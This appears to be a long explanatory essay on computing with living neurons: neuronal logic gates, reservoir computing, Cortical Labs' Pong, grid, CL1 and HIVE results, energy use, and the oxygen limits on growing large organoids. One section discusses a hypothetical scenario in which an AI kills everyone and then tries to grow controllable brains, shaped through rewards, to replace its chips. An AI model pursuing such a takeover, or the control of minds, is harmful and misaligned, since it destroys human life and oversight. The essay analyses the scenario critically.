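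Two cultures also differ, even if the same person prepares them the same way. In Küchler's networks, some clusters had a single cell and others had tens, and the voltage needed to get a response varied. A company can load the same weights onto a million identical chips, but someone who found the right pulses for one dish of neurons would have to search again for the next.

Nobody knows the learning rules of neural tissue well enough to work backwards from a desired behaviour to the stimulation that would produce it. Engineers train an artificial network by calculating how a small change in each weight would affect its error, then adjusting the weights to reduce that error. That calculation requires knowing every weight. Barros, López Bernal and Scherer (2026), in *Biological-Hybrid Intelligence*, note that living tissue has no accessible equivalent of this method. The rule that neurons active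 at the same time strengthen their connections is a useful approximation, but an experimenter can't use it to identify which of a billion synapses caused a mistake.

### How long it would take to load a model

Suppose someone solved all of these problems except the shortage of electrodes. Each of 1,000 channels can now reach any synapse it likes and set its strength exactly, at a rate of one synapse per second. Loading a model with a trillion weights would then take:

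10¹² weights ÷ 1,000 weights per second = 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years

Copying the same model to a computer over a fast network takes 80 seconds. The table gives the loading time for other numbers of channels and for a whole brain with 10¹⁴ synapses.

| Channels | Time to set 10¹² weights | Time to set 10¹⁴ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 32, the stimulation sources on Küchler's array | 990 years | 99,000 years |
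| 1,000 | 32 years | 3,200 years |
| 26,400, every contact on the array | 1.2 years | 120 years |
| 1 million | 12 days | 3.2 years |

Judging by the table, the shortage of channels seems to be an engineering problem that someone might solve. Drift could be harder to fix. If a synapse kept its setting for 30 days, 1,000 channels could set 2.6 billion synapses before the first ones needed setting again. That is about 0.25% of the model, and the rest would always be out of date, however long the loading continued.

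Brains avoid this problem because their synapses adjust themselves. A child's 10¹⁴ synapses can all change in the same afternoon, each in response to the activity around it, without needing an outside channel to reach them. This lets a brain learn but also makes it very hard to program.

### Logic gates made of neurons

One can control where neural tissue grows instead of programming it afterward. In *Reliable neuronal logic devices from patterned hippocampal cultures*, Feinerman, Rotem and Moses (2008) coated glass with a substance that cells cannot stick to. They scratched lines and triangles into the coating with a metal tip mounted in an office plotter, then covered the scratches with proteins that cells do stick to. Neurons settled only inside the shapes. The team let the individual connections form by themselves and used bursts, in which nearly all the neurons in an area fire together,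 as signals.

The simplest device consisted of two broad strips of neurons joined by a bridge less than 50 micrometres wide. Only about 120 cells sent axons across the bridge, so a burst had to be strong to set off the neurons on the far side. In the recording shown in the paper, only bursts above 80 per cent of the maximum strength got across. Two such bridges leading to the same area made an AND gate, which fired when bursts arrived from both sides within about a tenth of a second of each other. Each device gave the wrong result about 6 per cent of the time.

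The team also made a diode, which passes signals in only one direction. Axons grow fairly straight, so a chain of triangles funnels most of them towards the tips. About three times as many axons crossed forwards as backwards. Working diodes had an error rate of 8 per cent, but only a fifth of the diodes worked well.

These error rates are low for such unreliable parts. The team estimates that a single connection between two neurons fails 64 per cent of the time. The devices did better because each used a hundred or more connections in parallel, so some failures made little difference. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed this way of making reliable machines from unreliable components.

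To make a clock, Feinerman and colleagues linked diodes into a loop 10 centimetres long. A burst went round up to three times before it died out. They also drew up a design for a NOT gate, which together with the AND gate would make a NAND gate (an AND gate with its output reversed). NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit, and with a clock and memory they make a universal computer. In the commentary *Logic gates come to life*, Wolf and Geisel (2008) agreed that all the elements were there, but noted that the parts were millimetres across, took about a second per cycle and would probably fail after dozens of operations.

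A simple sum shows how far this is from a useful computer. A textbook circuit for adding two binary numbers uses nine NAND gates per digit. Turing's two numbers need 17 binary digits, which makes 153 gates. If each gate has a 7 per cent error rate, the average for the 2008 devices, the chance that all 153 work correctly is

0.93¹⁵³ ≈ 0.000015, or about 1 in 66,000

Building three copies of each gate and taking a majority vote would reduce the error rate to 1.4 per cent, but only if the voting circuit made no errors. That circuit would also be made of neurons, so it could make errors too.

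Later teams have improved the components. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence*, a 2023 review, lists neuronal diodes with success rates of 85, 92 and 95 per cent, and one that works between two neurons. Küchler and colleagues grew their two-input networks in silicone channels. The output neurons could reach the input axons through tunnels 250 nanometres wide, too narrow for the axons to grow back through. These networks behaved like OR or AND gates when the inputs differed in voltage, and like NOR or NAND gates when the inputs differed in frequency.

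But whether a network counted as an OR gate or an AND gate depended on the threshold the researchers chose for reading its response. One gate's output also could not directly serve as the next gate's input, because the inputs were voltages or frequencies and the output was the time until the first impulse. A computer could translate between them, but Küchler and colleagues point out that the computer would then be doing part of the work. They also doubt that copying ordinary logic circuits is a good use of neurons, since it ignores what neurons do well.

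### Using tissue without programming it

Reservoir computing avoids the problem by leaving the tissue as it is. An experimenter sends in a pattern of pulses and records the activity at many electrodes, which gives a list of numbers. A computer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get an answer. Only those weights need training, and the computer can find the best ones in a single calculation by fitting them to examples with known answers.

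This works because the tissue responds to combinations of inputs. Suppose the task is to compute XOR from two inputs, *a* and *b*, each of which is 0 or 1. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* alone gives the right answer in all four cases. But suppose that one electrode follows *a*, another follows *b*, and a third picks up a signal *c* that appears only when both inputs are active. Then

answer = *a* + *b* − 2*c*

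gives 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 0 when both are. Nobody had to design the third signal. A large, complicated network produces many such signals by chance, and the fitted weights pick out the useful ones. Activity from earlier inputs also lingers for a while, so the system can respond to sequences.

The drawback of using neural tissue as a reservoir is that nobody has optimised the tissue for the task. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reservoir may have to be much larger than a fully trained network to be as accurate. It also reports that researchers have made reservoirs from a bucket of water and from the bodies of soft robots. A culture that works as a reservoir is therefore not necessarily doing anything that only neurons can do. With 1,020 recording channels, each output has only 1,020 trained weights, which need refitting if the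 tissue drifts.

Training by feedback is meant to change the tissue itself. A computer turns information about a task into pulses, interprets the culture's response as an action, and then delivers further stimulation that depends on how well the action worked. Schottlender and colleagues trace this approach to experiments by Shahaf and Marom in the early 2000s. The experimenter doesn't need to know which synapses to change.

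However, the experimenter must find stimulation that the tissue can learn from. Zhou and colleagues gave cultures the task of steering towards food on a simulated six-by-six grid. The sensor had three readings (food to the left, food ahead, and food to the right or behind), and there were three possible moves. The team tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings on 26 cultures, which took over 4,000 hours. Of the 64 combinations it shortlisted, 12 led to consistent learning, with better scores than a standard learning program got from the same number of moves. Some of the rejected settings might have worked with a longer trial, but the search was still large for a task with three inputs and three outputs.

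Light offers finer control than electrodes. In optogenetics, researchers give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that a flash makes them fire or stops them from firing. They can limit the gene to one type of cell and aim the light at chosen neurons. This could provide many more input channels, though light scatters in tissue and little of it reaches deep cells. Light controls when a neuron fires but doesn't set the strength of its synapses, so an experimenter would still have to change those indirectly.

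Editing the genome would change the tissue as it grows, without requiring a channel to each cell. But the genome is too small to list a large model's weights or a brain's connections. It would have to hold a short set of growth rules, like those Zador's team used for small artificial networks, and nobody knows how to write such rules in DNA.

### What an AI could do with grown tissue

The most convenient option for an AI would be to run its existing weights on neural tissue, because it could then keep copying itself. According to Fischer and colleagues, engineers would need to simulate the material accurately enough that weights trained in the simulation also work in the real thing, and to set its properties reproducibly. They currently can't do either with living tissue. The brain isn't evidence that tissue can run existing weights, since no brain has ever run weights that came from somewhere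 else. An AI could instead train the tissue by rewarding it for matching the AI's own answers, as Yunits's design would allow. If that worked, the tissue would imitate the AI in the situations it had practised, but it might behave differently in others.

Tissue could also do one specialised job inside a larger machine. Barros and colleagues imagine a robot in which cultured neurons process signals from touch and movement, while a conventional AI keeps the map and plans the route. The retina offers some support for this idea, since it is paper-thin and, on Moravec's estimate, does the work of a billion instructions per second. Moravec also estimates that a specialised machine may need only a tenth of the resources of a general-purpose one, but it has to be replaced when the task changes. Components like these could make a limited stock of chips go further, but an AI would still need fabs because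 the rest of the machine would run on chips.

The brain is much better evidence that a new mind can be grown to do the work itself than that neural tissue can run arbitrary programs. Everyone who has designed a bridge or repaired a power station first grew up and learned how. An AI that needed engineers could try to raise some without solving the problem of writing to synapses, but the engineers might not want to work for it.

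A mind raised this way would have its own memories, habits and aims. The AI would have a lot of influence over it, since the AI would control its food and everything it sensed, and could reward it from the first day. People have bred working dogs that are eager to please. But parents also have great influence over their children, who still grow up to disagree with them. A mind that could maintain power stations could also sabotage them, or pretend to be loyal until it had the chance.

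The AI could try to grow a brain without the parts that produce hunger, fear or ambition. Nothing in nature shows that such a brain would learn to do useful work, because every animal that learns has drives of some kind. Mouse tissue would be less likely to plot against the AI, but also less able to run a power station.

In Byrnes's scenario, the AI kills everyone and then has to replace its failing chips. If it replaced them with brains that had their own minds, it would have to teach them first, and it would then depend on them much as it had once depended on people. When the last chips failed, the AI would stop running, and its aims would outlast it only if those brains chose to pursue them.

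## What computers made of living neurons can do so far

Researchers have trained living neurons to play Pong and to steer through a simulated grid, and have used them to help read Braille. In all of these experiments, a conventional computer converts information about the task into signals for the neurons and their activity into output, and sometimes the computer learns too. To know how much the neurons contributed, researchers have to run the same software without them, or with neurons that have no chance to learn.

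### Pong and pole balancing

The Melbourne company Cortical Labs made the field famous in 2022 with a system called DishBrain. Its researchers grew neurons on an electrode array and connected them to Pong, a computer game in which a paddle slides up and down to intercept a ball. They used about 800,000 cells, according to Science in Public's *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. According to Scientific American, the software represented the ball's path relative to the paddle by stimulating neurons at matching points, and moved the paddle according to activity in another part of the culture.

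The neurons received a regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and random pulses when it missed. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, bases the method on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems are driven to predict their surroundings. If that is right, a culture will keep changing its activity until fewer random pulses arrive. Kagan describes the method in Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*.

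*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reported longer rallies within five minutes of play. Dishes without cells did not improve, and neither did cultures that played without feedback. Because the cultures without feedback had living cells and played the same game, comparison with them suggests that the neurons changed in response to feedback. The neurons still missed often, though, and the software had made the game very simple by reducing everything on the screen to the ball's position and a choice between up and down, so the neurons only had to link the two.

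Steve Potter's group reported goal-directed learning in rat neurons in 2008, before DishBrain. They used dozens of electrodes, while DishBrain had thousands.

In *Goal-directed learning in cortical organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues (2026) trained mouse organoids to keep a pole upright on a simulated cart. A learning program on an ordinary computer chose which neurons to stimulate during training. Most organoids did better with the program's choices than with random stimulation or none. The tissue could evidently change in useful ways, but the program was learning too, so some of the improvement was due to the program.

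### A test designed to isolate the neurons

Zhou and colleagues used the grid task to search for good pulse settings, and they also tried carefully to separate what the neurons did from what the software did. Most of the team works for Cortical Labs, and the rest work for Honda's European research institute.

Electrodes in the middle of the array all stimulate the neurons at the same rate, which is slow, medium or fast depending on which of three readings the food sensor gives. Three recording regions, one for each possible move, surround the middle at equal distances. The software makes the move assigned to the region whose activity is highest relative to its normal level. The pulses don't favour the correct region, and the software's settings stay fixed during a run, so the neurons have to learn which region should respond to which rate.

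Zhou and colleagues measured how often the move matched the sensor reading. Random moves would match a third of the time. Each run had five episodes of 30 moves, with two minutes' rest between episodes.

| Runs | Match in first episode | Match in fifth episode |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 per cent | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Best 10 per cent | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Worst 1 per cent | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Best 1 per cent, regions reassigned to the wrong moves | 0.32 | 0.29 |
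| Same settings, liquid without cells | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Random guessing is a better standard for the cultures than the dishes without cells, which scored far below it. The best cultures beat random guessing, though nearly all of their improvement came in the last episode.

Selection is also a problem, because the best 1 per cent of many noisy runs will include some lucky ones. Reassigning the regions doesn't rule this out, because the team had picked those runs for scoring well with the correct regions. The best settings also produced learning in cultures other than those used to find them, which is stronger evidence. When the team swapped only left and right, the match still rose from 0.33 to 0.41, so much of what the neurons had learned was when to go forward.

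The cultures outscored a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard program that learns by trial and error with an artificial neural network. The network was tiny, with eight units in its hidden layer, but the team tuned it by trying about 9,500 settings. Given the same number of moves, the cultures that used the best settings scored 1.18 times as much as the DQN in one long episode and 1.25 times as much in five short ones. The DQN needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. With 200 times as many, it levelled off at about 75 per cent of the maximum score.

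The neurons learned from fewer moves, which is interesting, but a program with three fixed rules (turn left if the food is to the left, and so on) would choose the move that matches the sensor every time without learning anything. The neurons were also slow. Even with the best settings, each move took 6 to 12 seconds (two to four seconds of stimulation, then feedback for twice as long), while a computer can simulate thousands of moves a second. Learning from few examples is most useful when each example takes time or money to collect, as with a physical robot but not a simulated grid. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their method would work with richer sensory input.

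### Sorting sounds and Braille letters

Other experiments use neural tissue to transform signals without necessarily teaching it a task. *Brain organoid reservoir computing for artificial intelligence* (Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes Brainoware, a system from Feng Guo's laboratory at Indiana University Bloomington. It used an organoid for reservoir computing, in which a computer trains only the readout. The team turned recordings of Japanese vowels into pulses whose position and strength represented features of the sound, and a computer used the organoid's activity to identify the speaker. Accuracy rose from about 51 per cent to 78 per cent over two days of training. When the team gave the organoids a drug that blocks changes in synapses, the improvement disappeared, which is good evidence that the organoid itself had changed. Ordinary software can identify such speakers more accurately.

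Laboratories can now do this kind of work without keeping their own organoids. FinalSpark, a Swiss company, keeps organoids on electrode arrays and lets researchers elsewhere stimulate them over the internet with Python programs. Each organoid is about half a millimetre across, sits on eight electrodes and can stay active for about 100 days.

In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) used this platform from the University of Bristol. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across the 26 letters of a Braille board, ten times at each of five depths, making 1,300 recordings. Software measured where, when and how strongly each letter pressed on the sensor and translated these measurements into pulses for the organoid. The software then counted the electrical events at each of the organoid's eight electrodes over the next half-second.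 A support vector machine, a standard program for sorting data into categories, used the counts to identify the letter.

The system was right 61 per cent of the time with one organoid and 83 per cent with three, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. The software extracted the useful features beforehand, and the support vector machine learned to interpret the organoids' responses. The organoids received no feedback and did not learn to read.

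An organoid cannot add information about the letter that the pulses lack, so an ideal program reading the pulses directly would do at least as well as one reading the organoid's response. An organoid might, however, put the information into a form that a simple program can use more easily. The jump from 61 to 83 per cent suggests that a single organoid loses or obscures much of the information, and that three organoids make different errors which partly cancel out. Liu and colleagues did find one advantage over a program that worked directly from the pulses. The three organoids gave more reliable results when the researchers added artificial noise or removed some data. The tissue may be responsible for that advantage, but confirming this would require a comparison with software designed to tolerate noise.

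### The CL1

The CL1, the commercial successor to the DishBrain laboratory experiment, costs $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. Its human neurons grow on an electrode chip inside a box that keeps them warm and fed. Capital Brief's *The Australian startup building computers out of human brains* reports that the box has artificial kidneys and a waste system. Customers can also rent time on units that the company runs.

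Accounts differ on how many neurons a unit holds. Scientific American says a unit can hold about 800,000, but Zhou and colleagues put at most 200,000 on a chip, and the company's later Doom demonstration also used 200,000. The larger figure is probably the unit's capacity.

Making a culture takes about three months. Zhou and colleagues turned stem cells into young neurons, froze them at 30 or 40 days, thawed them onto a coated chip and let them mature for another 60 days. They also added 70,000 astrocytes to some cultures. Once installed, the cells last up to six months, so a lab must start growing replacements about halfway through the life of the current batch. Whatever a culture has learned is lost when it dies.

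The life support also needs human help. In three of the four groups of cultures in the grid study, people changed the liquid by hand every day, while the fourth relied on the CL1's own pump.

Outside researchers have begun using the machine. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) used a CL1 at Dresden University of Technology to sort handwritten digits. Their software translates each digit into pulses, classifies the digit from the neurons' response, and then rewards or punishes the neurons. They tested several ways of translating the digits. This matters because the translation itself can do much of the sorting.

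In March 2026, Cortical Labs unveiled what it calls a biological data centre in Melbourne and said it was building another in Singapore with the data-centre company DayOne. The Melbourne site has 120 CL1 units, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). The technology is still years or decades from challenging ordinary computers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026).

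The Singapore site, a single rack of 20 units, opened at the National University of Singapore in August 2026. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) multiplies 20 units by 800,000 neurons each to get 16 million, about as many as in a frog's brain. Nexithon Technologies gives 200,000 neurons per unit, which would make 4 million. With either figure, the comparison with a frog is only about the number of neurons, because the rack holds 20 separate cultures, while a frog has one connected brain, which it uses to see, jump and catch flies.

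### Doom and the "hive mind"

In early 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots enemies. Their character was clumsy and died often. An independent researcher, Sean Cole, had built the system at a hackathon that the company organised with Stanford University.

Cole paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, and the combination did better than the algorithm alone. This suggests the neurons contributed something, but it is weaker evidence that they learned than the grid study provides. The algorithm could learn to use the neurons' responses even if the neurons never changed. It might also benefit from their unpredictability, since trying unusual moves can help a learner find better ones. One could separate these effects by training the algorithm again with random signals, or recordings from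 the same culture, in place of the living neurons. If the living neurons still did better, a test without feedback would show whether they had learned or were only acting as a helpful filter.

Cortical Labs then connected 15 CL1 units into a system called HIVE and presented it at a conference in Washington in October 2026. In a symbol-recognition test, connecting seven units raised accuracy from about 80 per cent to 99 per cent, according to *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026). The company says the units seemed to divide tasks efficiently among themselves without anyone teaching them to.

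A simple vote could produce most of that improvement. Suppose that each of seven units is right 80 per cent of the time, that they make their mistakes independently, and that there are only two symbols to choose from. The majority is right if at least four units are right:

P = Σₖ₌₄⁷ C(7, *k*) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.967

Here C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* units out of seven. If there are ten symbols and the wrong answers are spread evenly among the other nine, the most common answer is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The neurons in different units don't have to work together, because ordinary software can count the units' answers.

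HIVE's second test was steering a character across a grid to a target. The DQN scored about 32 per cent of the maximum and the best single CL1 scored 40 per cent, which Zhou and colleagues reported as a 1.25-fold lead. The score rose to about 70 per cent when several units decided jointly on each move, and to about 80 per cent when the researchers divided the task into parts and assigned each part to a group of units.

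A fairer test would compare the 15 cultures with 15 DQNs that could also vote and specialise. In the earlier grid study, a single DQN reached about 75 per cent after much more practice, so HIVE's advantage may again be that it learns from fewer moves.

HIVE addresses the problem that cultures drift and differ from one another. In WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026), Johnson Zhou, who works on the system, says that combining cultures reduces the effect of their differences. If one group of neurons stops responding, the others can carry on. WATTBA also warns that the figures are preliminary and come from the company itself.

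### Power per neuron

The energy efficiency of the brain is one of the main reasons for building such machines. Cortical Labs says that a CL1 uses about 25 watts. Zhou and colleagues measured 67 units over two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, slightly more than a whole human brain uses. A brain has about 86 billion neurons:

20 watts ÷ 86 billion neurons ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts per neuron

The table compares this with the CL1 and the Singapore rack. IO+ says the rack would use 800 to 1,000 watts, including life support. The second row rounds a unit's power up to 30 watts.

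| Machine | Power | Neurons | Power per neuron, compared with a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CL1, measured | 22.7 W | 200,000 to 800,000 | 120,000 to 490,000 times |
| One CL1, rounded up | 30 W | 200,000 to 800,000 | 160,000 to 650,000 times |
| Singapore rack | 800 to 1,000 W | 4 million to 16 million | 215,000 to 1.1 million times |

These ratios mostly reflect the equipment. If a cultured neuron uses as much power as a neuron in a brain, 800,000 of them use about 0.0002 watts, so nearly all of the 22.7 watts must go to the pumps, heating and electronics. Most of that equipment would use about the same power with twice as many cells, so a box with more cells would look more efficient even though each cell used the same power.

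Scaling up by buying more units would be expensive, and it would produce many small cultures rather than a brain. Each unit holds 800,000 neurons, so matching the number in one human brain would take 107,500 units. They would use about 2.4 megawatts and cost $3.8 billion at the current price, and someone would have to replace the neurons every six months.

Comparisons with GPUs are even less informative. Zhou and colleagues mention that a workstation with a GPU may use around 600 watts, and IO+ notes that some AI racks use more than 100 kilowatts. A CL1 uses far less, but the comparison is fair only if both machines do the same work. Nobody has published a benchmark that compares the Singapore rack with ordinary servers.

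The grid task allows a rough comparison of energy use. A CL1 takes 6 to 12 seconds to make a move and uses about 140 to 270 joules. If the sensor reading is its only input, the DQN chooses a move with 32 multiplications, eight to reach the hidden units and 24 to reach the three outputs. A cheap microcontroller could do that with far less than a thousandth of a joule. Training the DQN takes more energy, but far too little to close the gap. Today's living computer is very inefficient for this task, as expected, since it has to keep hundreds of thousands of cells alive and the task only requires choosing between three moves.

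Zhou and colleagues object to rating neurons in FLOP/s per watt because there is no agreed way to convert what neurons do into FLOP. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to claims that neurons are more efficient than chips. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving neurons and chips the same task, requiring the same score, and measuring all the energy each uses, including energy for life support and learning.

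### Why these machines still need fabs

According to a 2025 review by Kagan and colleagues, each of these systems has three parts: the cells, the hardware that stimulates and records from them, and the software that controls the whole system. The software needs a processor, and Cortical Labs says on its website that its neurons grow on "our custom chips". All of these machines therefore still depend on chip factories.

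The electrodes are the easier part to replace. Zhou's cultures grew on arrays with just 60 electrodes, and FinalSpark places its electrodes 0.2 millimetres apart, tens of thousands of times coarser than the details of an advanced processor. A simple workshop with old-fashioned lithography could probably make such an array. The computing is modest too. Each FinalSpark array has 32 channels, which it samples 30,000 times a second at 16 bits:

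32 × 30,000 × 16 ≈ 15 million bits per second

An old laptop can handle that much data, so in Byrnes's scenario an AI could run these machines on salvaged chips for as long as the chips lasted. But every CL1 needs its own electronics, so expanding the system would require more chips. Grown tissue would reduce an AI's need for fabs only if each chip could support far more useful tissue than it does today.

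### The dispute over claims

Some of the strongest claims come from headlines. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) is about a system that beat one small DQN. Edwards makes a similar claim in her headline but explains in the article that the results don't apply to every type of AI. In October 2026, Cortical Labs' neurons also controlled a robot dog. The headline *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) is misleading because the neurons run on a fraction of a milliwatt, too little to power the dog. "Guide" is more accurate in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026), though it is generous to call half-millimetre organoids "brains" that can "read".

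Researchers and companies also make large claims. Guo told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times the brain's power, or 20 megawatts, to match it. Carlsmith's best estimate is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain, and current chips could supply that on about a kilowatt. Even 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the high figure that Zhou and colleagues cite for the brain, would take about one megawatt at the same efficiency. Guo's comparison is also about a whole human brain, and an organoid doesn't necessarily have a proportional share of the brain's abilities.

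In Cortical Labs' own research, the best cultures of neurons chose correctly about half the time among three moves. The company goes well beyond this result when it advertises that its neurons need little energy or training data to "master complex tasks". It also advertises that they "taught themselves how to play Pong", which leaves out the engineers who designed the feedback.

In interviews, Kagan presents biological computing as an additional tool, not a replacement for chips. He told Scientific American that a pocket calculator will always beat him at long division, but that the best AI can't yet walk into a stranger's house and find a way to make a cup of tea. Cortical Labs also has drug testing in mind. Kagan says that neurons respond differently to drugs when they are playing a game, so a culture that plays badly could still be useful to a pharmaceutical company.

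The most heated argument has been about the word "sentience" in the title of the 2022 Pong paper. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci et al., 2023) objected that the experiment did not justify such language. Kagan and his co-authors defended their wording in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (2023). They had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, a definition broad enough that it might include a thermostat that adjusts itself to a household's habits.

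Most readers take "sentient" to mean able to feel. The Spectator quoted the technical definition and concluded that the researchers had acknowledged creating something "in some sense, aware". The Pong experiment measured rallies and electrical activity, neither of which shows whether the cells felt anything. Kagan says the system is less complex than an insect, and compares asking whether the neurons like Doom to asking whether a computer likes its reward function.

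## Growing neural tissue to the size of a brain

The tissue in all of these machines is tiny. A brain organoid can grow to 3 or 4 millimetres across and contain up to a few million cells, while a human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres and contains 86 billion neurons. Matching that volume would take nearly 40,000 of the largest organoids. Stem cells multiply readily, but the cells in the middle of a large clump suffocate, and this is the main obstacle to growing larger tissue.

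Much of the work on larger tissue comes from medical researchers who want better models of disease or organs for transplant. Cortical Labs and FinalSpark aren't trying to rebuild a brain, according to Spichak (2026) in *Biocomputing*.

### Why the middle dies

An organoid has no blood supply. Oxygen reaches its cells by diffusion, the gradual spread of randomly moving molecules from where they are plentiful to where they are scarce. Cells near the surface use up the oxygen before it gets far. Only cells within 200 to 400 micrometres of the surface get enough, according to *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* (Vijakumaran, Anjum and colleagues, 2026). Shaking or stirring the liquid around the organoid brings fresh oxygen to the surface but doesn't carry it any deeper.

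A flat sheet of neurons with fresh liquid on both sides gives a simple estimate of how thick living tissue can be. The distance from either surface to the middle is *L*. If each cubic metre of tissue uses *M* moles of oxygen a second, *ML* moles must enter through each square metre of surface every second to supply the tissue between it and the middle. The flow falls steadily to zero at the middle as cells use the oxygen, so it averages *ML*/2.

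Fick's law, the basic rule of diffusion, says that the flow equals *D* × Δ*C*/Δ*x*. Here *D* measures how easily oxygen moves through the tissue, Δ*C* is the drop in oxygen concentration, and Δ*x* is the distance over which it drops. The concentration can't fall by more than *C*, its value at the surface. At the greatest depth that oxygen can reach, therefore:

*ML*/2 = *DC*/*L*, which gives *L* = √(2*DC*/*M*)

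Liquid in contact with air holds about 0.2 moles of oxygen per cubic metre, and *D* is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second. For *M*, one can use a measurement from pig brains outside the body. They used about 2 millilitres of oxygen a minute per 100 grams, according to Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019), in *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*. That is about 0.015 moles per cubic metre per second, so:

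*L* = √(2 × 2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.2 ÷ 0.015) ≈ 0.00023 metres, or 0.23 millimetres

A sheet can therefore be up to about 0.46 millimetres thick, and the formula doesn't limit its length or width. A sheet with the volume of a human brain would cover 2.8 square metres, about the size of a double bed, and all of it could live. If the same tissue were a solid ball 13.5 centimetres across, only the outer 1 per cent would get oxygen, and the cells deeper inside would die.

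A bed-sized sheet of neural tissue would make a poor brain. It would be about 1.7 metres along each side, ten times as long as a human brain, so signals between distant parts would have much further to travel.

Supplying more oxygen helps only modestly, because the depth it reaches in the tissue grows with the square root of its concentration. Replacing air with pure oxygen would raise the concentration about fivefold but the depth only 2.2-fold, and too much oxygen damages cells.

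A small ball of tissue can be somewhat thicker than a sheet because oxygen enters from every side. Vijakumaran and colleagues cite a model in which a uniform ball of neurons can grow to a diameter of about 1.4 millimetres at most. Organoids can be larger, such as 4 millimetres across, because their most active neurons sit near the surface, while the inside contains less active cells or pockets of fluid.

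### How many blood vessels a brain needs

A brain gets round this limit with blood vessels that carry oxygen to the cells. If parallel vessels run through the tissue and each one supplies everything within a distance *R*, each cubic millimetre needs 1/(π*R*²) millimetres of vessel, with *R* in millimetres. The review *Dynamic microenvironments for bone organoids* gives 100 to 200 micrometres as the usual estimate of how far oxygen can usefully spread in cultured tissue.

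| Furthest distance from a vessel | Vessel per cubic millimetre | Vessel in 1.3 litres |
|---|---|---|
| 150 micrometres | 14 mm | 18 km |
| 100 micrometres | 32 mm | 41 km |
| 25 micrometres, roughly as in a living brain | 510 mm | 660 km |

The vessels in a brain-sized culture would also need to carry blood or a good substitute for it, because ordinary culture liquid holds too little oxygen. At the pig brains' rate, 1.3 litres of tissue would use about 26 millilitres of oxygen a minute. A litre of culture liquid holds only about 4.5 millilitres, so a pump would have to push nearly 6 litres a minute through the tissue, even if the cells extracted all the oxygen. A litre of blood carries around 200 millilitres of oxygen, nearly all of it attached to haemoglobin.

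Engineers can now design a network of blood vessels much faster than they can make one. Stanford's *Designing blood vessels for 3D printed hearts* (2025) describes software that planned a million vessels for a human heart in about five hours, some 200 times faster than earlier methods. The software simulates blood flow, keeps the branches from colliding and joins them into a closed loop with one entrance and one exit. Every cell in the design lies within about 100 to 150 micrometres of a vessel.

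No 3D printer can yet make anything so fine. The largest network the team printed had 500 branches. To test whether printed channels can keep cells alive, the researchers made a thick ring of human embryonic kidney cells with 25 channels through it and pumped in liquid carrying oxygen and nutrients. Many of the cells close to the channels survived. But the channels were only holes in a gel, without the muscle and lining cells of real blood vessels.

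Even the million-vessel design is coarse compared with a living heart, which may have more than 2,500 capillaries in a cubic millimetre. If those capillaries ran in parallel, each would feed only the tissue within about 11 micrometres. The Stanford team hopes that the smallest vessels will grow by themselves between the printed ones. It also reports growing enough heart cells for a whole human heart, which supports the view that building blood vessels is a bigger problem than supplying cells.

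### Attempts to grow larger organoids

The simplest way to keep an organoid alive is to keep it thin. *Overcoming diffusion limits to advance brain organoids* (Qian, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut organoids into slices 500 micrometres thick, close to the limit for a sheet, and trimmed them every month as they thickened again. New neurons kept forming and moving outwards for at least 150 days, and they settled into separate deep and upper layers. Slices grown on a porous support, with liquid below and air above, produce longer bundles of axons than whole organoids do, but they can flatten badly. Slicing produces healthier tissue for experiments but limits its size.

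Other teams add endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, hoping that the tissue will grow its own vessels. The cells form tubes, but many are dead ends, and they don't connect to an inlet and an outlet, so no pressure drives liquid through them. Most are also less than 5 micrometres wide. A tube's resistance to flow is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its width, so halving the width increases resistance 16-fold. Qian concludes that these tubes don't relieve the shortage of oxygen in the middle of the tissue, and that their value lies in the chemical signals that pass between vessel cells and neurons.

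*Emerging Regenerative Medicine for Spinal Cord Injury*, a 2026 review, describes a more encouraging experiment by Cakir and colleagues, in which vessel-like networks reduced oxygen shortage and cell death inside brain organoids. Both accounts could be right, since signals from vessel cells might help neurons survive even if the networks deliver no oxygen. According to the review, the networks still form at random, and nobody has reliably connected them to an outside pump. *Advance in creating organoids could aid research, lead to treatment* (Bai, 2025) reports that heart and liver organoids can now grow their own vessels, but neither is brain tissue.

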